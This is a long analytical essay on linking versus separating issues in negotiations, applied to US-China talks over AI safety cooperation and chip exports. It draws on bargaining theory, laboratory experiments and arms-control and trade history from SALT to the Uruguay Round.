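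The reason for starting with the easy issue is to signal how much the buyer wants the uncertain good, not to build trust. A buyer who does not much want that good, but whom the seller suspects of wanting it badly, can make a generous concession on the easy good and wait for the rest. A buyer who did want it badly would lose too much from the combined concession and delay to do the same, so the seller can infer from the early concession that the buyer is not so eager. In the 2000 version of the paper, Busch and Horstmann stressed that the parties take up issues one by one only in this situation and otherwise bargain over everything at once.

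Chips are a hard issue in this sense because Chinese officials know better than Americans how much their industry needs Nvidia's products. If Bessent is right that Chinese companies would rather build their own, the Chinese government could show this by making a major concession on AI incidents and leaving chips for later. But China gave up little in the easy agreements so far, such as the 2024 nuclear statement, so Washington could learn little from them about how much China needs chips.

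Negotiators may also pay too much attention to the biggest issue. *The Focusing Effect in Negotiations*, by Karle and Canidio, models two parties who do this. In their model, if the other issues are important enough, the parties may leave out an issue that belongs in the agreement or include one that does not, and in extreme cases the talks collapse. Parties who foresee the problem may sign an incomplete agreement first and finish it later. Panama and the United States did something similar before their negotiations over the Panama Canal, when they signed three preliminary agreements that guaranteed Panama minimum results on some issues. Such guarantees narrow the remaining dispute without requiring the parties to settle everything at once.

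### Approval at home

The analysis so far treats each country as a single decision maker that knows what it would lose from a deal, but real leaders need support at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the legislators, agencies, companies and voters whose approval they need. He called the agreements a leader could get approved at home that leader's "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

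Combining issues can widen the range of agreements that could win approval at home, because it gives more people a reason to support the deal. An American chip company has little direct interest in a hotline for AI accidents, but it might lobby for a package that included both the hotline and sales to China. A package can also compensate people who lose from one part of it. Voters in a town that loses jobs from one measure may accept it if another measure in the package brings the town more jobs than it lost. If legislators vote on the two measures separately, the losses from each are easier to see, and somebody will campaign against each.

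Adding chips to a safety agreement also brings in new opponents. Members of Congress who want to stop chip sales have no particular reason to attack an incident channel, but if it came with export licenses, they might try to block both. This is probably the best domestic argument for separation in Washington, where chip exports attract more attention than an incident channel would. Domestic politics on the Chinese side is less clear. Companies that train AI models would presumably welcome more American chips, while Chinese chipmakers would face stronger competition. Leaders in Beijing might also find it awkward to defend a safety agreement that left American restrictions in place, since it could look like they had accepted them.

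Leaders may therefore describe a package as separate deals, or separate deals as a package, depending on the audience. When Bessent said that the November accord on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", he offered Americans who distrust China a reason not to see it as a concession.

Opposition at home can strengthen a negotiator abroad. An American official who can truthfully say that Congress would never accept a certain chip sale has a good reason not to offer it, and the Chinese side may settle for less. But every negotiator has an incentive to claim such opposition, and the other side cannot easily check. A government that exaggerates its domestic problems may persuade the other side that no deal is possible. De Dreu (2014) wrote that constituency pressure often hinders agreements that would benefit both sides. A leader who expects such pressure might keep difficult subjects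 separate to have fewer audiences to satisfy at once.

### Tests in the laboratory

All these models assume that negotiators can find the good packages. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) tested whether people can. They paid 930 participants at the University of Valencia, 510 of them in the main tests, to bargain over three items in pairs of one buyer and one seller. For each item, a computer drew the buyer's value and the seller's cost at random between 0 and 33, so only about half the items were worth trading. Participants could make offers at any time but could not talk. After the first minute, each negotiation had a 4% chance of breaking down every ten seconds.

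Some pairs could make offers only on single items, while others could also make them on any combination. The researchers also varied what participants knew. Some knew only their own values or costs, others also knew the total gain available from all three items but not which items it came from, and another group knew everything.

Bochet and colleagues found that bundling made a clear difference only when participants knew the total. Of the items worth trading that offered a gain of 8 or less, pairs who could bundle traded 72%, compared with 54% for pairs who had to negotiate item by item. The whole difference came from negotiations in which more than one item was worth trading. Bundling had no significant effect when participants knew only their own side or when they knew everything.

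Knowing the total gain from a deal can help a buyer find the right package without learning the cost of each item. Suppose a buyer values each of three items at 50 and knows that the total gain is 20. The seller's costs are 40, 90 and 40, but the buyer does not know this. The buyer can offer 30 for any single item, 80 for any two and 130 for all three. Only the offer for the pair without the expensive item covers the seller's costs, so the seller accepts that one. Here the buyer keeps the whole gain, but if the seller could make counteroffers, the buyer would have to share it.

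Governments discussing AI may be confident that both sides would gain from avoiding an accident, but they rarely have an agreed figure for the total gain from an accident channel, test sharing and chip licenses together. They seem more like the participants who knew only their own side, for whom bundling did not help much. This is a reason not to expect too much from packages, although governments have advisers and months to think, while the participants had a few minutes.

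When the gains were large, more information made agreement less likely. For items with a gain above 15, people who knew only their own side reached agreement 91% of the time, compared with 79% for those who knew everything. Bochet and colleagues attributed the difference to risk-taking and conflicting ideas of fairness. People who could see a large gain held out for more of it, some of them for too long.

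They also warned against starting with simple issues. Participants tended to make offers on single items first and try combinations later. Once they had traded one item, they no longer knew how much gain remained in the others, so an early trade could prevent a better package deal. Participants also demanded a larger share of bundles. Those who knew the total asked on average for about 52% of it in offers on single items and about 78% in offers on all three, so they needed time to reach a compromise. Bundling worked less well in a version where participants could only make take-it-or-leave-it offers.

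This advice is in tension with the case for starting with easy issues. The usual reason for starting with them is that keeping small promises builds trust. The experiment was not a fair test of that case, because partners were anonymous and changed every round. Trust could matter more between rival governments that meet year after year. They could also make offers on several issues at once because they lack trust. In *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) studied such offers as a way for negotiators with low trust to reach joint gains. A negotiator who does not believe what the other side says about its priorities can still learn something about them from the packages it rejects.

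### How many issues people can handle

Negotiators may miss better deals even if a larger agenda contains them. Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, pooled results from 38,063 negotiations, all on tasks in which both sides could gain by trading concessions. The number of issues made no significant difference to joint gains up to three issues. Beyond three, negotiations with more issues had worse results. The studies used different tasks, so something other than the number of issues may explain part of the decline. In data from 21,271 negotiations, they found no effect on how often talks failed altogether. An AI agenda that ran from microchips to image labels would have well over three issues.

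People who negotiate over a long list of issues may divide it up badly. *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022) reported four experiments with 815 participants. Those who faced more issues divided them into many small groups instead of a few large ones. This separated issues that they should have traded against one another, and the agreements got worse.

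How people group the issues also matters. *Resolving the Complexity-Flexibility Dilemma in Multi-Issue Negotiations* (2025), by researchers at Leuphana University in Germany, describes six experiments with 1,602 participants. Dividing the issues into groups helped when the useful trades were within a group and hurt when they were across groups. Participants did better when they negotiated small groups of issues but then considered those groups together as parts of a whole.

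The result applies fairly directly to chips. If the most valuable trades are between one kind of safety cooperation and another, such as incident reports for test methods, governments lose little by negotiating safety separately. If the only trade that interests China is safety cooperation for chips, separate talks hide the one exchange that could produce a serious agreement. The experiments can't show which of these is true of the United States and China.

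In a related set of experiments, *Structuring success* (2026) compared grouping issues into formal packages with leaving all issues open at once. Packages led to better joint results when there were many issues, particularly if negotiators used them throughout the talks. In a second experiment, packages helped only when negotiators kept them open until the final agreement. If they closed one early, they could no longer trade its contents for something in another package. The gains came from judging the other side's interests more accurately and from logrolling, which means conceding on a less important issue to gain on a more important one.

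In Aalen University of Applied Sciences' announcement *Mastering negotiation complexity* (2025), Ingmar Geiger, a professor there, advised negotiators to avoid partial agreements, because they limit what the parties can still trade. The announcement also recommends forming packages of issues at the start and moving items between them as needed. Diplomats would find this difficult, because negotiators in one track often have no authority to make concessions in another.

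There is also some evidence for a middle course. Herbst, Kemmerling and Neale (2017), in *All in, one-at-a-time or somewhere in the middle?*, ran buyer-seller simulations with 676 students. Negotiating three of six issues at a time was the most effective strategy but the least efficient, so better deals took more effort. Packages that mixed issues on which both sides could gain with issues on which one side's gain was the other's loss did better than packages of only one kind. This mildly supports pairing a shared risk with a contested one. But the contested issues in a sales simulation are matters such as price, which don't affect either side's military strength.

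### What students bargaining over money cannot show

Negotiation studies with students differ from diplomacy most importantly in what the two sides are bargaining over and what happens after they agree. The students' inexperience is the usual complaint, but it is probably a smaller problem, since diplomats also get tired and lose track of long lists. Diplomats' larger teams may help them handle complexity, but they also make it easier to split related issues among people who do not speak to each other.

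In the Valencia experiment, participants argued over fair shares even though one person's profit did not harm the other in later rounds. In a hard security dispute, governments may fear that the other side will use its gains against them, so they seem unlikely to be more relaxed about large gains to a military rival. The worked example includes this worry only as a fixed cost, c, to country 1. If country 1 also disliked every additional chip that country 2 received, the zone of possible agreement would shrink further.

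The experimenters also carried out the agreements, so a buyer could not promise to pay and then refuse. A government, however, can accept chips and stop sharing safety data a year later. Linking the issues could deter this, because the other government could respond by stopping the chips. It could also do harm, since an unproven accusation about chips might end the exchange of safety data too. The experiments ended when the participants signed, so they could not measure either effect.

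The participants in Valencia also could not be forced into a bad package, because even those allowed to bundle could make an offer on one item alone and leave out anything not worth trading. Bochet and colleagues therefore tested permission to combine issues, which is much safer than a rule that nothing can pass unless everything does. The pooled studies have a similar limit. They used tasks designed to leave room for mutual gain, so their finding that more issues did not cause more failed talks cannot be extended to an issue on which one side cannot accept giving way. In the c = 4 case, which involves such an issue, a strict package prevents an agreement that both countries could otherwise have reached.

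## What happened when arms-control negotiators linked or separated issues?

Unlike participants in bargaining experiments, arms-control negotiators have to give up things that protect them from each other. Since 1969 they have tried strict packages, narrow deals and links to conduct that has little to do with weapons. The four episodes below are not a fair sample, because they are well known for going very well or very badly in some respect. Each outcome also has several possible causes.

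### Nixon's linkage and the SALT agreements

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet Union was pressing for talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. His predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, had tried to keep such talks separate from other disputes. Nixon rejected this approach in a letter to his secretaries of defense and state, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He was willing to treat minor matters such as scientific exchanges separately, but on the main issues he wrote that Soviet leaders could not enjoy cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another. He wanted to decide when to hold arms talks in light of progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations over Vietnam, and to keep open the option of not holding them.

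Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, linked arms talks to political disputes partly to gain leverage, but also because they thought the topics were connected. Kissinger told reporters that political conflicts had caused the most dangerous crises of the previous twenty years, and that the balance of arms had caused almost none. If arms talks went ahead alone, they might act as a "safety valve" that made political conflict easier to sustain. Nixon told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that an arms agreement by itself would create "a sort of euphoria of peace".

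Nixon softened the policy two weeks after the letter, when he assured congressional leaders that progress on political problems was not "a condition" of progress on arms. He still wanted progress on several issues at once, but he never said how much would be enough, which makes the policy hard to evaluate.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, with no settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East. Within the talks, the American delegation insisted on a narrower link, between missile defenses and offensive missiles. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit defenses first, but the Americans wanted to limit both because the number of missiles a country thinks it needs depends on the defenses they must get through. The two governments agreed in May 1971 to work on both. A year later in Moscow, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic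 Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Linking these two closely related issues helped the negotiations.

The wider linkage nearly stopped the Moscow summit. North Vietnam had launched a large offensive with Soviet weapons, and a few weeks before the summit Nixon responded by bombing the country and mining its harbors. Kissinger recalled in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that these actions threatened everything he had tried to build through his private channel to Moscow. If Soviet leaders had applied linkage as Nixon described it, they would have canceled the summit, but they received him while he was attacking their ally.

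Defenders of linkage can argue that Moscow put up with this because it wanted better relations overall, including trade. But Nixon had visited Beijing in February, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to avoid a quarrel, and both sides wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defenses. Nixon signed the arms agreements without getting the restraint in Vietnam he had hoped for in 1969. Congress later tied Soviet trade privileges to emigration.

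Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, was less inclined to use linkage. When Soviet forces helped Ethiopia in its war with Somalia, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to delay the second round of SALT in response, but the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, disagreed. Carter kept the talks going but warned that Soviet conduct in Africa would make a treaty harder to ratify. He and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. On January 3, 1980, the White House (1980) announced that Carter had asked the Senate to delay the treaty, although he still believed that ratifying it was in the country's security interest.

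Carter thus accepted a link between the treaty and the invasion that his own view of the treaty did not require, because he needed two-thirds of the Senate and few senators wanted to vote for an agreement with Moscow that winter. It is unclear how much difference the invasion made, since the treaty might have failed in the Senate anyway. Nineteen senators had already signed a letter expressing serious concerns about it, according to the State Department. The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* describes the letters and petitions against the treaty that Robert Byrd, the majority leader, received from his own state. A newspaper report from January 1980, now in the CIA's public reading room, described disagreement over whether the treaty had been moribund before the invasion.

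The two governments nevertheless kept roughly to the treaty's limits until 1986, when President Ronald Reagan abandoned them. So the link prevented ratification but did not end restraint, since each side still preferred the limits to an open race. Brzezinski thought instead that a firmer American response in Africa would have made Soviet leaders more cautious and might have saved SALT. This seems doubtful. Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* attributes the invasion to a perceived need to support an ideological ally, and a treaty that the Senate might have rejected anyway gave Soviet leaders little reason to hold back.

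### The package at Reykjavik

The strongest evidence for separation comes from a dispute over missiles in Europe. In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, which could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO decided in 1979 to station comparable American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits. In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any such missiles. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on space-based defenses against nuclear missiles. The American missiles, including the Pershing II, arrived in Europe at the end of that year, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks.

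Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, at first favored separate negotiations on the European missiles. When he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he offered a package instead. The two countries would halve their strategic arsenals and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, each keeping 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. In exchange, both would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records, confine work on space-based defenses to laboratories. Reagan called the proposals very encouraging but would not accept the laboratory restriction. The leaders had settled the main terms on the European missiles, but they went home without an agreement on those or anything else.

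This is the case in the worked example above where conceding one issue would hurt a country so much that the package has no zone of possible agreement. Reagan saw SDI as protection for civilians and would not trade it for any number of missiles. His secretary of state, George Shultz, later thought that the United States would have lost very little by accepting the laboratory restriction, because SDI would have stayed in the laboratory for two decades anyway. If Shultz was right, Reagan misjudged the loss, but a negotiator has to deal with the loss as the other side sees it.

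Gorbachev had better reason to link strategic arms to SDI than to link the SS-20s to it. A country with good missile defenses might strike first and count on them to stop its rival's weakened retaliation, so the rival would be unwise to cut its own long-range missiles. The SS-20s had much less to do with SDI and were mainly leverage. Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that he needed them to delay SDI's deployment.

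The package also helped Gorbachev at home. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, report that the Defense Ministry accepted zero missiles in Europe only as part of a compromise that included limits on SDI. Officials in Moscow were not sure how strictly to hold to the package. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*, the chief Soviet arms negotiator suggested that a separate missile accord was possible two days after the Reykjavik summit, but two days later the Foreign Ministry's spokesman said that "we cannot divide this package".

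### Gorbachev unties the missiles

Four months after the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev separated the European missiles from the rest of his arms-control package. Savranskaya and Blanton describe an impassioned memorandum of February 25, 1987, in which his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to do so. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev had to sign a separate treaty on those missiles first if he wanted one on strategic arms while Reagan was still president. He pointed to American politics, where a presidential election was approaching and the right wing of Reagan's party was strong.

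The Politburo discussed the idea the next day. Minutes published as the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* show that little of the discussion concerned the missiles' military value. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, called separation a step backwards but raised it anyway because he doubted Washington would ever accept a comprehensive settlement. Yegor Ligachev, a senior party official, said separation would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defenses. Gorbachev wanted to repair the damage that resuming nuclear tests had done to his reputation. He also asked whether he could "sell" the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador who had spent more than twenty years in Washington, told him the Americans wanted neither.

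Gorbachev announced the decision on February 28, but he separated only one issue from the rest. The text that Soviet negotiators handed over, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, proposed an immediate agreement on medium-range missiles in Europe but still made cuts in strategic arms depend on keeping weapons out of space. So Gorbachev gave up the link that was mostly leverage and kept the one where he thought the issues were really connected. Reagan (1987) welcomed the change three days later as the removal of "a serious obstacle".

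Later in March, Soviet negotiators tried to move shorter-range missiles into separate talks as well. This time the Americans objected. Reagan (1987) replied that the two leaders had agreed at Reykjavik to constrain those missiles too, so that an agreement on the longer-range ones would be effective. A ban is worth less if a country can replace the banned missile with one of slightly shorter range. The American position was still consistent, since Reagan wanted to separate issues that blocked the missile deal but include any that could undermine it.

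He got most of this. Soviet leaders agreed to eliminate the shorter-range missiles too, including the new Oka, which they had tested only to 400 kilometers, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. The army had to destroy 239 Okas. Gorbachev made the concession while Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was out of the room. The defense minister, who called it a "state crime", lost his job in May 1987 after a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane beside Red Square. That December, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

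### Was separation the reason for the INF Treaty?

Fischer calls the link between SDI and missile cuts a tactical error that let one disagreement block everything. She says the two sides agreed quickly once Gorbachev dropped the link. The dates fit her account, but other pressures were also pushing him toward a deal.

Reagan credited the 1987 missile treaty to Western strength and the firmness of the allies. That pressure explains why Gorbachev wanted a treaty much better than it explains why he got one in 1987 and not in 1986. Kieninger describes NATO's 1979 decision as intertwining deployment and negotiation, so that the alliance would not get one without the other. Gorbachev said in an interview published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012) that deploying the Soviet missiles had been a mistake, because it had allowed the United States to bring in the Pershings. But the Pershings had been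 in Europe for almost three years by the time of the 1986 Reykjavik summit, and the leaders still failed to agree there.

One could also see the treaty as the result of a series of Soviet concessions, of which untying the package was only one. The National Security Archive (2019) lists the untying as the first of several changes Moscow made to meet American demands, and Savranskaya and Blanton call the agreement hugely unequal. But Gorbachev had made some of the largest concessions before he untied anything. By the end of Reykjavik he had accepted zero missiles in Europe and stopped asking for British and French weapons to be counted, and this was not enough while he kept the package together. Other concessions, such as giving up the Oka missile, came afterwards, and the treaty might have failed without them.

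A harder objection is that Gorbachev may have been able to separate the issues only because SDI had come to matter less to him. Soviet scientists had told him that the system was unlikely to work, and Savranskaya and Blanton think his fear of it had faded by early 1987. If so, the episode is much less encouraging for governments whose dispute is still getting worse. But the minutes show that on the day he agreed to give up the SS-20s, he was still talking about using them to delay SDI. He was probably less afraid of SDI than before, but not indifferent to it.

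Gorbachev also expected to gain from a narrow treaty. At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev's European Gamble* suggested that he hoped to encourage antinuclear movements in Western Europe and weaken NATO's remaining nuclear deterrent. The Politburo minutes contain many remarks about European opinion, which is consistent with this.

The best comparison is with strategic arms, which Gorbachev left in the package. He and Reagan both wanted a treaty on strategic arms but did not complete one, although they finished the INF Treaty in 1987 after separating it from the package. Soviet negotiators dropped their demand for a prior agreement on space weapons in 1989, and the two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. START would have taken longer in any case because strategic weapons were a more complicated subject. Still, this comparison and the failure at Reykjavik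 together make it fairly likely that the package delayed the INF Treaty. They are weaker evidence that separation would have worked if Gorbachev had seen nothing to gain from removing the missiles.

### US–Russian talks after the invasion of Ukraine

By 2022, New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections. The two governments had also begun a dialogue on strategic stability and had met three times under President Biden. The United States broke off that dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States was thus the first to link nuclear talks to the war. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western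 support for Ukraine, but said Russia would respect the treaty's numerical limits.

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, again proposed separating arms control from other disputes with Russia. He offered talks without preconditions on managing nuclear risks and on what should follow New START. Russian officials refused. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in January 2024 that Russia could not discuss arms control with a government that was helping Ukraine fight it, and accused the Americans of wanting to inspect Russian nuclear sites as if nothing had happened.

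Russia had a strategic reason to refuse. Fear of nuclear escalation made Western governments more cautious about arming Ukraine, and nuclear talks might have reduced that fear. The talks would have given the United States information and predictability but weakened Russia's ability to deter Western involvement. Ukraine may not have been the only obstacle. Moscow had long wanted to discuss missile defenses and the British and French arsenals, and it had reason to doubt that the Senate would approve any treaty Biden signed. If Moscow expected the talks to achieve little, it had little to lose by making Ukraine a condition.

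By the time New START was about to expire, the two governments had switched positions, with Russia now wanting the narrow arrangement and the United States tying it to China's participation. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump turned down the offer and let the treaty lapse in February 2026 without trying to negotiate a successor, as Daryl Kimball complained in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China.

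The United States has some reason to link Russian and Chinese weapons, because if it must deter both countries, the number of weapons it wants depends on both. But China has little reason to join. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). By making Chinese participation a condition, Trump gave Beijing a sort of veto over limits on Russian weapons. Kimball would separate the two problems by having the United States and Russia resume talks on a successor to New START, and asking all five recognized nuclear powers to freeze their forces in the meantime.

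Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the same day that Trump and Xi discussed military AI. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. They did not agree on any limits or steps toward them. The rest of their statement covered reform of the United Nations, oil production and complaints about the International Criminal Court. Kimball considered the new dialogue useful but far from sufficient, because the five powers have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 with no tangible results on arms control.

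Xi's public remarks did leave a small opening. The Arms Control Association noted that he did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. China may have kept its condition and stated it only in private. It had already set another condition in 2024, when it halted arms-control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan.

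### What the Iran nuclear deal left out

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by about two-thirds for ten years, and to keep its enriched uranium below 300 kilograms and far from weapons grade for fifteen years. It also agreed to accept close inspection. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. The agreement did not limit Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups in Lebanon, Syria, Iraq and Yemen, and the United States kept separate sanctions for those.

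The negotiators did not separate the issues completely. Iran wanted the United Nations to lift restrictions on arms sales and missile work along with the nuclear sanctions. In the last days of the talks the parties compromised, and the Security Council kept an arms embargo for five years and missile restrictions for eight. The parties put these limits in the resolution that endorsed the deal rather than in the deal itself.

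Supporters of the Iran nuclear deal argue that a broader agreement was impossible. Iran had an old and weak air force, and regarded missiles as its main defense against Israel and the United States. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had authorized talks only on the nuclear program. Iran's conduct in the region would have been even harder to include. Israel and Saudi Arabia had the most at stake but were not part of the talks, and Russia, one of the six powers negotiating with Iran, supported the same side as Iran in the Syrian war. The six powers could keep a common position on centrifuges because they did not also have to agree on Syria. Iran might also have asked for a freer hand in the region in exchange for nuclear concessions. An American negotiator who considered an Iranian bomb the greatest danger would not have wanted to make that trade.

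Critics answer that the omissions made the agreement easy for a later president to abandon. Iran tested ballistic missiles within months of signing, and it had more money to spend on its allies once the sanctions were gone. Americans who cared mainly about those problems therefore saw a government they distrusted getting richer in return for concessions only on its nuclear program. Trump withdrew in May 2018, citing the missiles and Iran's conduct in the region, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

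The omissions probably contributed to the withdrawal, but other causes mattered too. Trump also objected to the nuclear terms, above all the expiry dates. In early 2018 Britain, France and Germany sought a supplementary agreement that would keep him in the deal, and by most accounts they came closer to agreement with American negotiators on missiles than on those dates. Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, where it would have failed, so Trump could leave without anyone's approval. Trump had also campaigned against the deal as Obama's failure. He might well have left a broader agreement, particularly if Obama had given Iran further sanctions relief in exchange for the missile limits.

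The attempt at a larger package did much worse. Two weeks after the withdrawal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo issued twelve demands covering enrichment, missiles, prisoners and Iran's allies across the region. Iran accepted none of them as a basis for talks. From 2019 it began to exceed the nuclear limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. A narrower American demand might also have failed, since Iran had just seen the United States leave a narrow deal. But the broad demands secured no missile limits and did not keep Iran within the earlier nuclear limits.

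Talks on restoring the 2015 Iran nuclear deal nearly succeeded in 2022, but issues outside the deal twice obstructed them. Russia briefly held them up by demanding that sanctions over Ukraine not affect its trade with Iran. Iran then wanted the United States to remove the Revolutionary Guards, its most powerful military force, from a list of terrorist organizations. Biden's officials replied that if Iran wanted concessions outside the nuclear deal, it would have to offer some too. Iran refused, and a later dispute over inspections ended what remained of the talks.

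In June 2025, during another round of negotiations, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. European governments brought back the UN sanctions that September. By November 2026, attacks in the Iran war had repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Associated Press. The narrow agreement constrained Iran's nuclear program for about four years, which was much less than its negotiators wanted but more than anyone achieved afterwards by negotiating over all the issues at once.

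### Why one side refuses to separate

A government can link two issues on its own by refusing to discuss one without the other, but it needs the other side's consent to separate them. In 2022 the United States unilaterally tied nuclear talks to the war in Ukraine, and in 2023 it could not separate them without Russia's agreement. Gorbachev's 1987 decision to separate issues fits this pattern, because Reagan had been asking him to drop the link, which Gorbachev himself had made.

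A government that refuses to separate the issues often thinks its rival wants the narrow agreement more. Nixon knew in 1969 that Soviet leaders were pressing for arms talks, and he tried to get their help in Vietnam in return. Gorbachev hoped that Reagan would trade SDI for deep missile cuts. Lavrov saw little benefit for Russia in Sullivan's offer. Each could have valued an agreement on the narrow topic and still refused because he thought he could get more by holding out. Nixon and Gorbachev both seem to have overestimated what the other side would concede.

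Iran and the United States could separate the nuclear issue from their other disputes in 2015 because each badly wanted something that a nuclear deal alone could provide. Iran needed relief from sanctions, and Obama wanted to stop an Iranian bomb without a war. The negotiations did not include those with the least to gain from the narrow deal, who were in Congress and in the governments of Israel and Saudi Arabia. The negotiators could sign the deal without their consent, but needed some of it for the deal to last.

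When American diplomats wanted to discuss AI risks apart from chips at Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials were in a position somewhat like Russia's a year earlier, with less to gain from the narrow topic. An offer to talk about safety "without preconditions" does little to attract a government that would rather discuss something else. The offer becomes more attractive if that government starts to fear AI accidents for its own reasons, as Gorbachev came to see his own advantage in removing the missiles, or if the chip controls come to matter less to it, as SDI came to matter less to Gorbachev. If neither happens, Washington may have to add something else China wants to the safety talks, or accept that China will keep raising chips.

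## How have trade negotiators used packages and dropped topics?

Trade negotiators often add a topic to win over a government that would otherwise refuse a deal, as Washington might have to do if China will not discuss AI safety as a separate topic. They have also dropped topics to rescue a negotiation. Governments have held enough trade talks for researchers to compare them statistically, which is hard to do with arms control. But the stakes are usually lower in trade, because a concession such as importing more rice may anger a country's farmers but does not make the country much easier to attack.

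### The Uruguay Round

For most of the period after the Second World War, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the main rules for world trade. Governments revised it in long negotiations called rounds. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, they produced several separate agreements. Each country chose which ones to sign, and rich countries kept protecting their farmers.

In 1986 ministers launched the Uruguay Round as a single undertaking, so that every country would have to accept the whole result. According to the United Nations' *Trade and Development Report 1994* (1994), they ruled out partial results to end the neglect of farming and textiles.

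The United States and other rich countries wanted rules on services, such as banking and telecommunications, and on patents and copyrights. Many developing countries had resisted both, but they wanted to sell more clothing and food. In the final deal, rich countries agreed to phase out their textile import quotas over ten years, and all members accepted the rules on services and minimum standards for intellectual property. Governments also had to replace farm import quotas with tariffs and then lower those tariffs. Developed countries had six years to cut them by 36%, according to *The Uruguay Round and Developing Countries*, an assessment published by the Commonwealth, and developing countries had ten years to make their cuts.

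A country that turned down the package stood to lose existing trade rights as well as the new benefits. The United States and the European Community left the old GATT when they joined its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), so any government that stayed outside the WTO would have lost its treaty right to low tariffs in the two largest markets. The package also let members punish cheating in one area by retaliating in another. In 2000 the WTO allowed Ecuador to suspend the intellectual property rights of European companies because European rules on banana imports broke trade law. Ecuador bought too little from Europe for tariffs alone to do much harm.

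European farm groups called the farm compromise a "death warrant", according to the *Introduction* to Davis's *Food Fights over Free Trade* (2003). Developing countries had a more lasting complaint about timing. The single undertaking made all countries sign at the same time but let them deliver at different times, and developing countries had accepted early obligations in return for later gains. Importing countries could leave about half of their textile trade under the old system until the last day of the ten-year transition, and they began by freeing products that had no quotas. Macroscan, an Indian economics site, described a "virtual standstill in textiles" and disappointing results in farming. Most developing countries had to meet the new intellectual property standards by 2000 and pay for the patent offices and courts to enforce them.

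### Christina Davis's test of linkage

In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), the political scientist Christina Davis tested whether packages open farm markets that governments would otherwise protect. She studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999 and found that formal links between farm and industrial issues made both more likely to open their markets. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), an earlier working paper on the same negotiations, explains her measurements and gives detailed estimates.

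She counted each product in each negotiation as a separate case, which gave her 267 cases to analyze. She then scored the strength of the link between farming and other sectors:

| Score | Type of negotiation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Farm products alone |
| 1 | Several sectors with loose ties, as in some two-country talks and those of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) |
| 2 | The Tokyo Round |
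| 3 | The Uruguay Round, and GATT disputes that covered farm and industrial goods in one complaint |

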